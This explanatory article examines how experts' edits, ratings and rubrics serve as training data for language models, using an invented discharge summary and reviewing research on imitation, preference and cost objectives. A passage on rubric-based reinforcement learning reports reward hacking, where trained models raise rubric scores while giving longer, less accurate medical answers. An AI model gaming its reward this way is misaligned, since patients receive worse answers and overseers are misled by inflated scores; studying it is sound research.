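# Expert corrections of AI outputs: what they teach a system and where they mislead

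## What an expert's correction is and what it can mean

Experts often correct what AI systems produce. A doctor revises a clinic note drafted by a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text how to write more of it. A translator rewrites a machine's sentence, and a programmer rejects a suggested function. Developers count these corrections to judge how good a system is, and they train later versions of the system on them. Both uses depend on the assumption that whatever the expert changed was wrong by the developer's standard and that the change put it right, which is hard to check.

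A *draft* is the AI output before an expert has worked on it. A *correction* is any response in which an expert indicates that the output should be different. The *intended standard* is the rule or goal by which someone meant to judge the output; for a medical summary, it might be accuracy to the patient's record. By these definitions, an expert can correct a draft that was already good, and the correction itself can be wrong.

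Corrections come in four main forms. The most informative is the *edit*, in which the expert rewrites the draft, producing a revised text called the *post-edit*. An *override* is a decision to act against an AI recommendation, as when software advises sending a patient home and the doctor admits him. A *rating* is a score, or a choice of the better of two outputs. A developer who sees two stars out of five learns that something was wrong, but not what. The fourth form is a mark against an *answer key*, which the expert writes in advance as a reference answer, a test or a scoring guide. Somebody else, often a program, marks the outputs later, so the expert may never see the output that fails.

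*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) argues that people who label, score or write data for AI systems are taking measurements. Measurement involves defining a concept, turning the definition into an instrument, applying the instrument and checking the readings. Edits don't fit this description well. A doctor who edits a draft note at the end of a long clinic is trying to get it signed, so a developer who later treats those edits as measurements of accuracy is relying on an instrument that nobody designed for that purpose.

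### A discharge summary

In this invented case, a language model has read the notes on a 71-year-old man with pneumonia and drafted his discharge summary. The summary is meant to reflect the patient's record accurately. A tired doctor revises the draft and signs it. Six lines of the summary are relevant here.

| Draft | Post-edit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Metoprolol 50 mg twice daily | Metoprolol 25 mg twice daily | The dose in the chart is 25 mg. She fixed an error. |
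| Pain in both thighs | Myalgia in both thighs | She prefers the medical word. |
| (nothing) | Potassium 3.1 mmol/L this morning | The laboratory phoned her. The model never saw the result. |
| Fluid restriction for low sodium | Fluid restriction for hyponatremia | The billing office wants the diagnosis by name. |
| Pneumonia in the left lower lobe | Pneumonia in the right lower lobe | The draft was true. She was thinking of another patient. |
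| No known drug allergies | No known drug allergies | The chart lists a reaction to penicillin. She missed it. |

The log that reaches the developer contains only the first two columns, and without the third, very different changes look alike. The repaired dose and the wrong lung each substitute one word in a clinical detail, so they have the same *edit distance* (the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the draft into the post-edit). "Myalgia" and "hyponatremia" both look like a doctor tidying up lay language, though she made one change from taste and the other for the billing office. The missed allergy looks the same in the log as the sentences she read, checked and rightly left alone.

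The potassium line is true and may well be the most useful thing the doctor added, but it is also an *ungrounded edit*, a change that rests on information the AI system never had. In the log, it looks as if the result had been in the notes and the model had missed it. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model that learns to imitate such edits may be learning to invent plausible laboratory results.

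Even changing "pain" to "myalgia" can alter a note's meaning. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-drafted notes with the versions that clinicians finalized, and its coding scheme gives this substitution as an example of a wording change that preserves meaning. Jeong and colleagues instead class rewriting a patient's lay language in standard clinical terms as a "specificity adjustment", one of the edits that alter clinical content. The second view has some merit. Myalgia is muscle pain, so if the trouble is in the man's hip joints, the new word is false. If the pain is muscular, the doctor has made a *preferential edit*, replacing one acceptable version with another she prefers. Nobody can tell from the two words alone which kind of edit it was.

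Researchers who work with real logs also have trouble telling why an expert made a correction. Guo and colleagues used an algorithm that aligns the words of the draft with those of the final note and lists what the clinician inserted, deleted or replaced. They had no audio of the visit and no statement of what the clinician was trying to do, so they decline to say why any given edit was made, or whether it came from personal style, local custom or caution about risk. They also did not verify that the drafts or final notes were clinically correct, or examine how the edits affected billing codes. They plan interviews to learn more about the reasons for the edits.

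Jeong and colleagues try to recover the reasons behind clinicians' edits. Their unit of analysis is the "atomic edit", the smallest change in the text that comes from a single intention of the clinician. This unit is sensible, but the log doesn't record intentions, so they had a language model infer them. In one of their checks, three nurse practitioners judged whether each of 25 edits reflected a general improvement or one clinician's personal preference. All three agreed on 16 of the 25. The sample is small, and a language model had simulated the edits, so there was no editing doctor whose reasons could settle the disagreements. Still, the result shows that people with the right professional background can disagree about the reason for an isolated change.

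### Agreement and correctness

Suppose the hospital sends the same draft to two more doctors. All three change "pain" to "myalgia" because they trained in the same place. All three miss the penicillin reaction because the allergy list on their screens is behind a tab that nobody opens. Their perfect agreement on both points reflects their shared training and screen layout, and provides little evidence about the quality of the summary.

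Measurement theory distinguishes *reliability*, whether a measurement comes out the same when someone repeats it, from *validity*, whether it captures what it was supposed to capture. The usual evidence for reliability is *inter-rater agreement*, the extent to which different judges give the same verdict on the same item, normally corrected for chance agreement. Researchers can also ask the same judge twice, some weeks apart, but hardly any do. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers reported such a check.

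Experts can agree closely and all be wrong in the same way. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from education. Suppose a research team defines "student engagement" as raising one's hand. Observers will agree about who raised a hand, but a system trained on their labels will miss every student who is quietly absorbed in the lesson. The same paper separates noise, the random scatter in judgments of similar cases, from bias, which is error in a consistent direction. The distinction matters to anyone hoping to fix the problem by hiring more experts. Extra reviewers would probably have caught the wrong lung, since three doctors are unlikely to have all had the same other patient in mind, but they will keep missing the allergy if they use the same screen layout.

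Low agreement is ambiguous. Harvey and colleagues distinguish several causes that look alike in the data but need different remedies, and most of them have a counterpart in the invented hospital. A doctor who writes the wrong lung has made an error, and feedback or training may help. If doctors differ over whether to add a phoned-in result, the instructions probably didn't cover the case, and retraining the doctors won't help. A reviewer who has the draft but not the chart lacks the information to judge the dose, however good she is. Some disagreements reflect the values or assumptions of the person judging. Sometimes the wrong person gave the answer, as when a developer wants human preferences but gets a language model's.

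The way researchers reach agreement can also make matters worse. Thomas and colleagues complain about studies in which researchers report discussing disagreements until the agreement statistic passed a threshold, without saying how they resolved them. Discussion works well when someone simply made a mistake, but when the item allowed two readings, this procedure removes that fact from the data.

Validity can't be checked directly for every item because, as Harvey and colleagues observe, if all the true answers were available, nobody would need the annotators. Teams often have experts label a subset and treat those "gold" labels as the truth. This works for testing whether cheaper annotators match experts, but if the aim is to test whether the experts themselves are right, it only compares experts with experts. Testing the experts requires information that does not depend on the same judgment,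 such as the chart, a later scan, or whether a program runs. It does not always require knowing the full answer. Harvey and colleagues note that one can know that a photograph of a tree does not show a strawberry without knowing what kind of tree it is.

### Standards that experts track and standards that they help to make

So far the intended standard has been something outside the doctor. Many corrections have no such outside standard, as when an editor improves a clumsy paragraph or a counsellor rewrites a chatbot's reply to someone in distress. It is much less clear what would count as a mistake by the editor or the counsellor.

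Plato's *Euthyphro* illustrates the difference. Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the pious acts are exactly the ones the gods love, but Socrates thinks the gods love them because they are pious, while Euthyphro thinks they are pious because the gods love them. The philosopher Crispin Wright calls this a dispute about the "order of determination", and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains how he generalizes it. Shape is the standard example of a quality that judgment only tracks. A surface is square or not whatever anyone thinks, so even a judgment made in ideal conditions can be false. On Wright's account, judgment partly determines colour. What a competent, attentive observer with normal sight judges in good light settles whether a thing is red.

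Some corrections are right or wrong depending on a fact that the expert doesn't decide. If a doctor changes the dose in a summary to 25 mg, she is right only if 25 mg is the dose in the chart. Likewise, whether a mathematician's verdict on a proof is right depends on whether the steps follow. A correction of this kind is wrong if it disagrees with the fact, however senior or careful the expert is, and even if a whole panel agrees with it. We have to specify which fact we mean, because the chart may itself contain a mistake, and a summary can then match the chart and still be bad for the patient. A doctor may also decide at discharge to lower a dose, and in that case writing it does make it the dose. That is a new order rather than a correction of the old one, but the two look identical in the log.

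Good prose is closer to colour. If every capable reader, reading carefully, preferred one version of a paragraph, that version would be the best one. An individual editor can still be wrong. Wright counts judgments of colour only when they are made under suitable conditions, which excludes people who are colour-blind, inattentive or looking in bad light. By analogy, a correction to a piece of writing is wrong when the editor skimmed the piece, misunderstood whom it was for, or would take the change back on a second reading. The analogy is weak in one respect, because the conditions for judging colour are easy to list and there is no agreed list for judging prose. Defining good conditions as those in which editors get the right answer would not solve this, since no evidence could then show that an editor working in good conditions was wrong.

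What a correction means also depends on how much of the standard the expert was asked to supply. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* (Shiner, 2011) discusses an example from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. A lieutenant tells a sergeant to take his five most experienced men on patrol. The sergeant has to use judgment, but he can pick the wrong men. If the lieutenant tells him to take any five he likes, no choice can violate the order, though it can still be foolish or unfair. Instructions to experts vary in the same way. "Change any dose that differs from the chart" leaves the doctor very little to decide, while "make this summary better" leaves nearly everything. Dworkin distinguishes both situations from a third, in which an official's decision is final because no one else may review it. A signed medical note can easily be final in this sense, which is no evidence that it is right.

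Many real standards combine facts, outcomes and expert judgment. In a reply to a person in distress, the crisis line number is either correct or incorrect, while whether the reply leaves the person safer depends on what happens next. Experienced counsellors partly settle by their own judgment whether the reply is warm without being cloying, and they may disagree. Thomas and colleagues describe a tutor's hint that one educator would call effective support and another would call giving away the answer, based on equally defensible views of teaching.

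Agreement among experts is therefore at best evidence of the right answer when that answer depends on a fact independent of them, and it may be poor evidence if they share a blind spot. But if the standard depends partly on judgment, agreement among careful, well-placed judges comes much closer to being the right answer itself.

### Where the corrections come from

Medicine now yields such corrections in bulk, mostly as a by-product of ordinary work. Ambient scribes listen to a consultation and draft the note, and each time a clinician revises one, both the draft and the signed version remain. Guo and colleagues sampled 200 notes from two commercial scribes at the University of California, Irvine, dated September 2024 to August 2025 and covering 73 clinicians in 33 specialties. Jeong and colleagues had access to 30,000 encounters from one scribe product, recorded between 2023 and 2026 at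 several American institutions. Clinicians also review drafted discharge summaries and messages to patients, and *Editing with AI* (2025) examines how doctors revise model-written answers to patients' questions, where they cut and added material as well as fixing errors. Developers already train models on such pairs, either to imitate the post-edit or to prefer it to the draft, and *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) compares such methods. Outsiders have less to work with because real edits from deployed clinical tools are not public, which is why Jeong and colleagues had to simulate theirs using a public set of hospital records.

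## How corrections become training data

A language model writes one *token* at a time, which is a short word or a piece of a longer one. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Training changes these probabilities, and when developers train on corrections, their choice of method determines which texts become more probable, which become less probable, and by how much.

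In *supervised fine-tuning*, the developer supplies target texts and adjusts the model to give them a higher probability. The procedure doesn't distinguish the good parts of a target from the bad, so a model trained on the invented discharge summary would learn both the corrected dose and the wrong lung.

*Preference learning* uses pairs of outputs with a verdict on which is better. Developers can use these pairs to train a *reward model*, a separate model that gives any output a numerical score. They then apply *reinforcement learning*, in which the language model generates many outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more probable. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical formula, the probability that a judge prefers output A to output B is σ(score of A − score of B), where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and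 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a two-point lead for A gives 0.88. A newer method, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model.

Every edit supplies such a pair, since the editor presumably prefers the post-edit to the draft. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, argue that these pairs are more reliable than those made by asking annotators to compare two finished translations. Annotators have to weigh fluency against faithfulness and terminology, and they agree less on such comparisons than on five-point ratings. A translator who rewrites a draft is trying to improve it, so there is little doubt which version she prefers. This is a fair point about preference, but it doesn't extend to correctness, because an editor can prefer a version that is wrong, as did the doctor who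 moved the pneumonia to the wrong lung.

### One log and three objectives

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* uses the logs that a writing or coding assistant produces in ordinary use. Each entry has a context x (for the discharge summary, the patient's notes and the instruction to summarize them), a draft y and the edited version y′. The same log can supply data for three training objectives. In the formulas below, π(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to text y in context x, π₀(y | x) is the probability under the original model that wrote the drafts, and ln is the natural logarithm.

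*Imitation* is supervised fine-tuning on the post-edits. The developer maximizes the average, over the whole log, of

ln π(y′ | x)

The draft doesn't appear in this formula at all.

*Preference* uses both texts. With DPO, the developer maximizes the average of

ln σ( β [ ln( π(y′ | x) / π₀(y′ | x) ) − ln( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ] )

The first ratio measures how much more probable training has made the post-edit, and the second does the same for the draft. The expression rises as the post-edit gains more than the draft. The developer chooses β, which sets how large the gap between the two gains must be before widening it further makes little difference.

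*Cost* discards the wording of the post-edit and keeps only the edit distance, c. The developer fits a function f(x, y) that predicts, from the context and the draft, how much editing will follow, by minimizing the squared error (f(x, y) − c)². Reinforcement learning then looks for a model whose drafts have the lowest average value of

f(x, y) + β ln( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

The second term penalizes drift from the original model. Without it, training could lead the model to produce strange texts that f happens to assign a low cost because the log contained nothing like them.

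### A dose and a list

Suppose the model drafts two discharge summaries of 300 tokens each. In the first, the doctor changes a dose from "50" to "25", which replaces one token, so the edit distance is 1. The second has every fact right but lists the medications in a paragraph. She turns them into a bulleted list, which adds 60 tokens of line breaks, bullets and short headings, so the edit distance is 60.

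When a model is trained to imitate the post-edit, each token adds a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. If the model gave the correct dose, "25", a probability of 0.05, the penalty is 3.0. If it gave each of the 60 layout tokens a probability of 0.3, they add 1.2 each, or 72 in total, which is 24 times the penalty for the dose. The summary's other 299 tokens, at a probability of 0.9 each, add about 32 in total, also more than the dose. The model can still learn the right dose this way, but nothing in the penalty marks that token as more important than the rest.

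The preference objective starts by treating the two edits equally. Before training, both ratios are 1, the brackets contain zero, and each pair has a penalty of −ln 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training then multiplies the probability of every new token by 1.65 and divides that of the rejected "50" by the same factor. With β at 0.1, the penalty on the layout pair falls to 0.05, because the small gains on its 60 new tokens add up. The penalty on the dose pair falls only to 0.64. Further training then pushes ten times as hard on each changed token in the dose pair as on each one in the layout pair.

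Berger and colleagues used a variant of DPO, with the same β, that sharpens the contrast because it aims for a fixed gap between the two texts. For the dose pair, reaching that gap means multiplying the odds of "25" against "50" by about 148. For the layout pair, it's enough to make each of the 60 new tokens 9% more probable. So preference learning keeps long edits from swamping short ones. But it protects all short edits equally, so if "myalgia" is a single token, replacing it with "pain" gets the same treatment as correcting the dose.

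Under the cost objective, the function f learns that the draft with the wrong dose costs 1 and the draft with the paragraph costs 60. A developer who then minimizes cost will trade 59 wrong doses for one unwanted paragraph and come out ahead. The penalty for drift makes this worse. For a given β, the ideal model under this objective produces each text y with a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) · exp( −f(x, y) / β )

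Suppose the original model was as likely to write the wrong dose as the right one, and as likely to write a paragraph as a list. If β is 10, the ideal model writes the paragraph 0.25% of the time and the wrong dose 47.5% of the time. (β is much larger here than in DPO because it is on the scale of edit distance.) Lowering β to 1 reduces the wrong dose to 27% but lets the model drift much further from the original.

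Edit distance measures how much text changed, so it can rank a doctor's minute of reformatting bullets above a two-keystroke fix to a dangerous dose. Dividing each distance by the length of the draft, as the experiments in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* do, leaves the order unchanged, with 0.003 for the dose and 0.2 for the layout.

### Drafts left as they were

When the doctor signs a draft without touching it, y′ is identical to y, and the three objectives draw quite different lessons.

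| Objective | Dose changed (1 token) | List reformatted (60 tokens) | Draft left unedited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Penalty of 3.0 on the new token | Penalty of 72 on the new tokens | A perfect target |
| Preference | Initial penalty of 0.69 | Initial penalty of 0.69 | No information |
| Cost | Cost of 1 | Cost of 60 | Cost of 0, the best possible |

Imitation trains the model on its own output, which increases its confidence in whatever it wrote, including "No known drug allergies" for the man who reacted to penicillin. In the preference formula, the two ratios are equal and cancel, so no change to the model can alter the result, and it learns nothing. The cost objective gives the draft the best possible score, so training pushes the model to write more like it.

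Unedited drafts can make up a large share of a log. Berger and colleagues trained on post-edited translations from English. In their Russian data, from Microsoft's software localization, 5,263 of 9,290 drafts had no edits, compared with 448 of 7,000 in their German data, from Wikipedia. A developer who trains only on preferences between drafts and corrections loses more than half of the Russian log, because an unedited draft has no correction to compare it with. Training the system to imitate the final text lets the developer keep the whole log, assuming that somebody read the unedited drafts and found them good.

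### Why developers combine the objectives

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* proves that each objective has a different weakness, assuming that editors tend to move a text towards a single best response. Imitation trains the model to reproduce the edited text, so half-finished edits are poor targets. If an editor fixes two of five problems and moves on, the model learns to stop there too, and collecting more such edits does not remove the error. The error shrinks only if editors are more likely to go straight to the best response, or if the original model was already close to it.

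Preference learning handles half-finished edits better, because a partly improved text is still better than the draft. But the logged pairs have to resemble the choices the trained model will face, and the less they do, the more pairs the developer needs. Learning from cost can also use half-finished edits, but it works well only if the original model produced good responses reasonably often and the cost is simple to predict. To be safe, the theoretical version assumes the highest cost for each text that is consistent with the log. The researchers say this is impractical to compute in general, and they didn't test the cost objective in their experiments.

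They tried two ways of combining the others. *Early ensembling* trains one model on the sum of the imitation and preference objectives, with a weight set by the developer. *Late ensembling* trains several models separately and chooses among them once people are using the system. It tries each model once, then picks the one with the lowest average edit distance so far, after subtracting a bonus for models it has seldom tried. The bonus keeps one unlucky draft from ruling a model out for good. Because the choice again relies on edit distance, it would favor a model that gets layouts right over one that gets doses right.

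The experiments used a language model to simulate human editors. Llama 3.1 8B wrote summaries and emails, and a larger model, Qwen 3 32B, edited them to fit a hidden list of style preferences, such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". The list depended on the type of source document. A thorough editor applied the whole list each time, while a partial editor applied a random selection from it, as a hurried person might. The researchers collected 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails from each kind of editor, trained on them, then measured how much a thorough editor changed in 200 new drafts. The figures below are average edit distances divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better.

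| Training | Summaries, thorough editor's log | Summaries, partial editor's log | Emails, thorough editor's log | Emails, partial editor's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Early ensemble | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Late ensemble | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, imitation nearly halved the editing of summaries when the log came from a thorough editor and barely reduced it when the log came from a partial one. Preference learning did best on emails, but on summaries, with the thorough editor's log, it did worse than no training, which the theory doesn't obviously explain. Models trained on preferences tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to trim the output. This may partly explain the poor result.

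Early ensembling was far ahead on summaries and nearly useless on emails from the partial editor's log. The researchers favour late ensembling because, in its worst setting, it fell short of the best method by less than the other methods did in theirs. The two closest scores were 0.159 and 0.161, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so those two methods are effectively tied on that measure. The pattern held when a different language model did the editing at test time. Since the hidden preferences all concerned style, these results don't show which objective would fix the most doses.

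Berger and colleagues also found that combining methods helps, this time with post-edits from real translation data. On one of their automatic quality measures, the untrained model scored 65 out of 100 for English to Russian. Preference training alone raised this to 73, imitation alone to 93.6, and imitation followed by a combined objective to 94.8. The untrained model often translated its instructions instead of the source text. Preference training changes the relative probability of two texts, so if both start out very improbable, they can stay improbable while the model keeps writing something else. Imitation makes texts like the post-edits probable, and preference training can then refine the choice among them.

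### Putting the editor's preferences into words

All the methods so far change the model, which is expensive if every user wants something different. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) proposed leaving the model alone and writing down what the editor seems to like. After each edit, a language model compares the draft with the post-edit and describes the preference that would explain the change, for instance "bullet points, informal, with emojis". When a new document arrives, the system looks up the most similar earlier ones, merges their descriptions into one and adds it to the instructions for the next draft. Users can read and correct the description.

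If an edit is smaller than a set threshold, the system makes no new inference and keeps its current description, treating the small edit as a sign that the description works. It does this because a language model asked to explain an untouched draft would describe the user as having no preferences. But even with a threshold of one token, the doctor's change from 50 to 25 falls below it and counts as approval.

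Gao and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4 as the editor. Across 200 documents, it reduced total edit distance by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with a system that learned nothing. A system given the true preferences from the start needed about 6,600 token changes for summaries, against 33,000 for the method. Seven human evaluators preferred the method's summaries in 73% of 15 comparisons with the best alternative, which showed the model past edits as examples.

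Researchers have since questioned both the test and the simulated editor. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) points out that some of the hidden preferences barely affect the text, because they are vague ("skillful foreshadowing") or describe what language models do anyway ("clear"). Four of the five preference sets for summaries include some version of "short" or "brief". A method can therefore score well on such a test without learning much about an individual.

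Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, ran a simplified version of the experiment with GPT-4o as the editor and then with people. With the simulated editor, inferring a written description of the editor's preferences reduced editing after a single document, and so did showing the model past edits. With people, the descriptions brought a significant improvement but past edits did not. Only eight participants were in the description group, and all of them seem to have done nothing but cut sentences. The system still didn't write shorter summaries for one user, because its description included that the user "shortened the summary significantly" but gave no lengths.

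Simulated and human editors also wrote differently. For an audience of children, the simulated edits averaged 157 tokens and the human ones 88. The sample was small, since only 30 of the 76 participants remained after dropouts and exclusions, but the result is reason for caution about any study that relies on simulated editors, including the comparison of objectives above. Gröner and Chiou also asked participants to rate each draft before editing it. Edit distance correlated only weakly with these ratings (−0.32), so how much a person edits a draft is a weak guide to how good they thought it was, even when the standard is their own taste.

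Written descriptions suit some corrections better than others. "Puts medications in a bulleted list" is useful to know about a doctor. But if the doctor corrects a dose, the same procedure might yield "prefers metoprolol at 25 mg", which would be dangerous advice for the next patient. Gao and colleagues assume that a hidden preference drives every edit, which is roughly true of edits to tone and layout but false of edits to facts.

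### Rubrics as rewards

An expert can also list the criteria for judging an output in advance, often with a weight on each. This list is called a *rubric*. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a language model checks each output against the criteria, and the result becomes the reward. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces the approach to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method that applied one fixed list of principles to every output. Many newer systems use a separate rubric for each question.

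Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the standard formula. If criterion j has weight wⱼ, and cⱼ is 1 when the output meets it and 0 when it doesn't, then

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

The rubric's weights include 1.0 for an essential criterion and 0.3 for an optional one. In the discharge summary, the correct dose is essential and the bulleted list is optional. A summary with the wrong dose and a neat list scores 0.3/1.3, or 0.23, while one with the right dose in a paragraph scores 0.77. Unlike edit distance, the rubric ranks the two correctly, because someone has stated which criterion matters more.

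Gunjal and colleagues compared several sources of rubrics on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. They trained models on about 3,500 of the conversations and tested them on 1,000 others. Models trained on the physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%. Rubrics that a language model wrote using a reference answer worked about as well, at 35.9%. Without the reference answer, the score fell to 32.0%. So expert knowledge helped, whether physicians wrote the rubric or a model wrote it from a reference answer. Training models to imitate expert answers directly gave only 20.4%. The test may favour rubrics, since it scores outputs against the same kind of criteria that the rubric-trained models learned to satisfy.

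Gains can also be modest. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a training run on instruction-following prompts with an average of 7.4 expert-curated criteria each. The average score on 81 prompts kept out of training rose from 0.756 to 0.795. The researchers picked the best of ten saved versions of the model using those same 81 prompts, so the true gain is probably smaller.

A model can also raise its rubric score while its answers get worse. This is a form of *reward hacking*, in which training improves the measured reward at the expense of what the reward was supposed to represent. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical questions using automatically generated rubrics and a reliable judging model. They had three leading language models compare its answers with those of the untrained model. These judges chose the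 trained model's answers on 86% of questions when given the rubric, but chose the untrained model's answers on 78% without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer.

One likely reason is that about 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, and under 9% depended on the answer being true or leaving something out. It's easier to list what a good answer should mention than all the ways it could go wrong. Physicians face the same difficulty. In HealthBench, their criteria put 76% of the weight on what an answer contains and 22.5% on its being true or leaving something out. A cheap judging model adds errors of its own. When Mahmoud and colleagues used one for training, the stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of the credit it newly awarded early in training and 65% later. A common mistake was giving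 full credit to an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

Adding up the points can also reverse the expert's priorities. If the discharge summary's rubric had three more optional criteria, making four worth 0.3 each, a summary that met all four but got the dose wrong would earn 1.2/2.2, or 0.55. One that got only the dose right would earn 0.45. The summary with the wrong dose would score higher, even though the expert ranked the dose above every other item.

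*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports this happening in practice. The researchers trained a small model on medical questions with summed, automatically generated rubrics. Its score on the HealthBench criteria specific to each question rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer clearly states that the patient needs emergency care. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

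The researchers found the incentive before training the model, by altering its answers to 300 clinical cases and recalculating the reward. Mentioning a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on average. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

Their remedy is to sort the criteria into a few groups, one for each phase of a clinical decision. A group counts only if the answer meets every criterion in it and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. An answer can then no longer make up for a missed diagnosis with other points in the same group, though success in one group can still offset failure in another. The score on the physicians' criteria recovered to 36.8, still below the untrained model's 54.1.

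## What theory says can be inferred from a correction

A developer can infer what a good text would be from a log of expert edits only by assuming some connection between the two. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* states its assumption as an equation, so we can calculate what a system would learn from editors who make careless errors, disagree with each other or all make the same mistake.

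### The balance equation

Take two versions, A and B, of one patient's discharge summary. Let q(A→B) be the probability that an editor who receives A turns it into B, and q(B→A) the probability of the reverse. Let π*(A) and π*(B) be the probabilities with which an ideal model would write each version. The *balance equation* is

q(A→B) / q(B→A) = π*(B) / π*(A)

If editors are three times as likely to turn A into B as to turn B into A, the ideal model writes B three times as often as A. If editors took turns revising the same text indefinitely, the share of time it spent as each version would settle at the ideal model's probability for that version.

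The balance equation leads in a few steps to the Bradley–Terry model, which preference learning uses to turn a difference in scores into the probability that one text beats another. A and B can enter the log as a pair in two ways. Either the original model drafted A and an editor changed it to B, or it drafted B and an editor changed it to A. Among such pairs, the share in which B is the post-edit is

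π₀(A) q(A→B) / [ π₀(A) q(A→B) + π₀(B) q(B→A) ]

where π₀ is again the probability under the original model. By the balance equation, we can replace q(A→B) with π*(B) and q(B→A) with π*(A). The ideal model here is the one from the cost objective, which writes each text with a probability proportional to π₀ · exp(−c/β), where c is the amount of editing the text would receive on average. After this substitution, π₀ cancels, leaving

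σ( [c(A) − c(B)] / β )

This is the Bradley–Terry model, with −c/β as the score. The published derivation omits the division by β, which changes the scale of the scores but not their order. So if editors obey the balance equation, preference training on their edits is justified. But the score has no term for truth, and the text that scores best is the one editors would change least.

Some ideal will fit any pair of editing rates between two versions, but the equation can fail with three. If editors tend to turn A into B, B into C and C back into A, no set of probabilities satisfies it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, notes that human preferences form such cycles when different qualities decide different comparisons.

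### Three small cases

The rates below are invented.

| What the editors change | First version to second | Second to first | Inferred odds for the second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose, right dose | 60% | 5% | 12 to 1 |
| Paragraph, bulleted list | 32.5% | 32.5% | 1 to 1 |
| Outdated advice, current advice | 5% | 50% | 1 to 10 |

In the first case, doctors who see a wrong dose fix it 60% of the time, and doctors who see the right dose change it to the wrong one 5% of the time. A learner, meaning any training method that relies on the balance equation, infers odds of 12 to 1 for the right dose. It therefore favors the right dose even though the doctors miss 40% of the errors. But a model with those odds still gets the dose wrong in one of every 13 summaries, because the learner cannot distinguish slips from preferences and treats the 5% as a weak preference for the wrong dose.

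Mistaken corrections become more of a problem as the model improves. Suppose it gets the dose wrong in 100 of 1,000 drafts. Doctors fix 60 of those but introduce errors into 45 of the other 900, so most of the logged pairs favour the right dose. If a later model gets only 40 wrong, doctors correcting at the same rates fix 24 and introduce 48 errors. Two-thirds of the pairs now favour the wrong dose, and preference training on them, with β at 1, would lower the model's accuracy from 96% to 92%.

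In the second case, one doctor turns 60% of paragraphs into lists and 5% of lists into paragraphs, while a colleague does the reverse. Each has a clear preference, with odds of 12 to 1. If the developer pools their logs, the learner infers a preference that neither doctor has. When they edit equally often, the two pooled rates are equal and the learner infers indifference. When the first doctor edits twice as many notes, it infers odds of about 1.8 to 1 for lists.

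More edits won't help unless the log records who made them. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about the annotators, no method that minimizes an average loss over the data can reliably estimate how much they disagree. According to a related result cited in the survey, identifying which types of annotator are in the pool requires rankings of at least three texts, and an edit log contains only pairs. According to *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), a learner trained on a mixed pool in effect applies a *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. The rule doesn't account for how much is at stake for the people who lose.

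In the third and most worrying case, suppose that all the doctors learned to stop a certain drug before surgery, but the guideline now says patients should keep taking it. When a draft gives the current advice, the doctors change it to the old advice half the time. When a draft gives the old advice, they change it to the current advice only 5% of the time. The learner therefore favors the old advice by 10 to 1. With 200 drafts of each version, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio is about 5 to 19. With 20,000 of each, it narrows to 9.4 to 10.6, so the extra data makes the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

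*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) shows that annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model if each annotator judges a text by its real value plus a personal bias, and if those biases are independent and share a particular distribution. If all the annotators learned the same false belief in training, their biases are not independent.

### Corrections that only have to be improvements

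*Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) proposes a model in which a system presents a result, the user returns a somewhat better one, and the system learns from the difference. The user never has to find the best result or give a score.

Let U be the usefulness of a text to the user, which the system never observes. Call the draft y, the post-edit y′ and the best possible text y*. A correction is *α-informative* if it closes at least a fraction α of the gap between the draft and the best text, after an allowance ξ, called *slack*, for corrections that fall short:

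U(y′) − U(y) ≥ α [ U(y*) − U(y) ] − ξ

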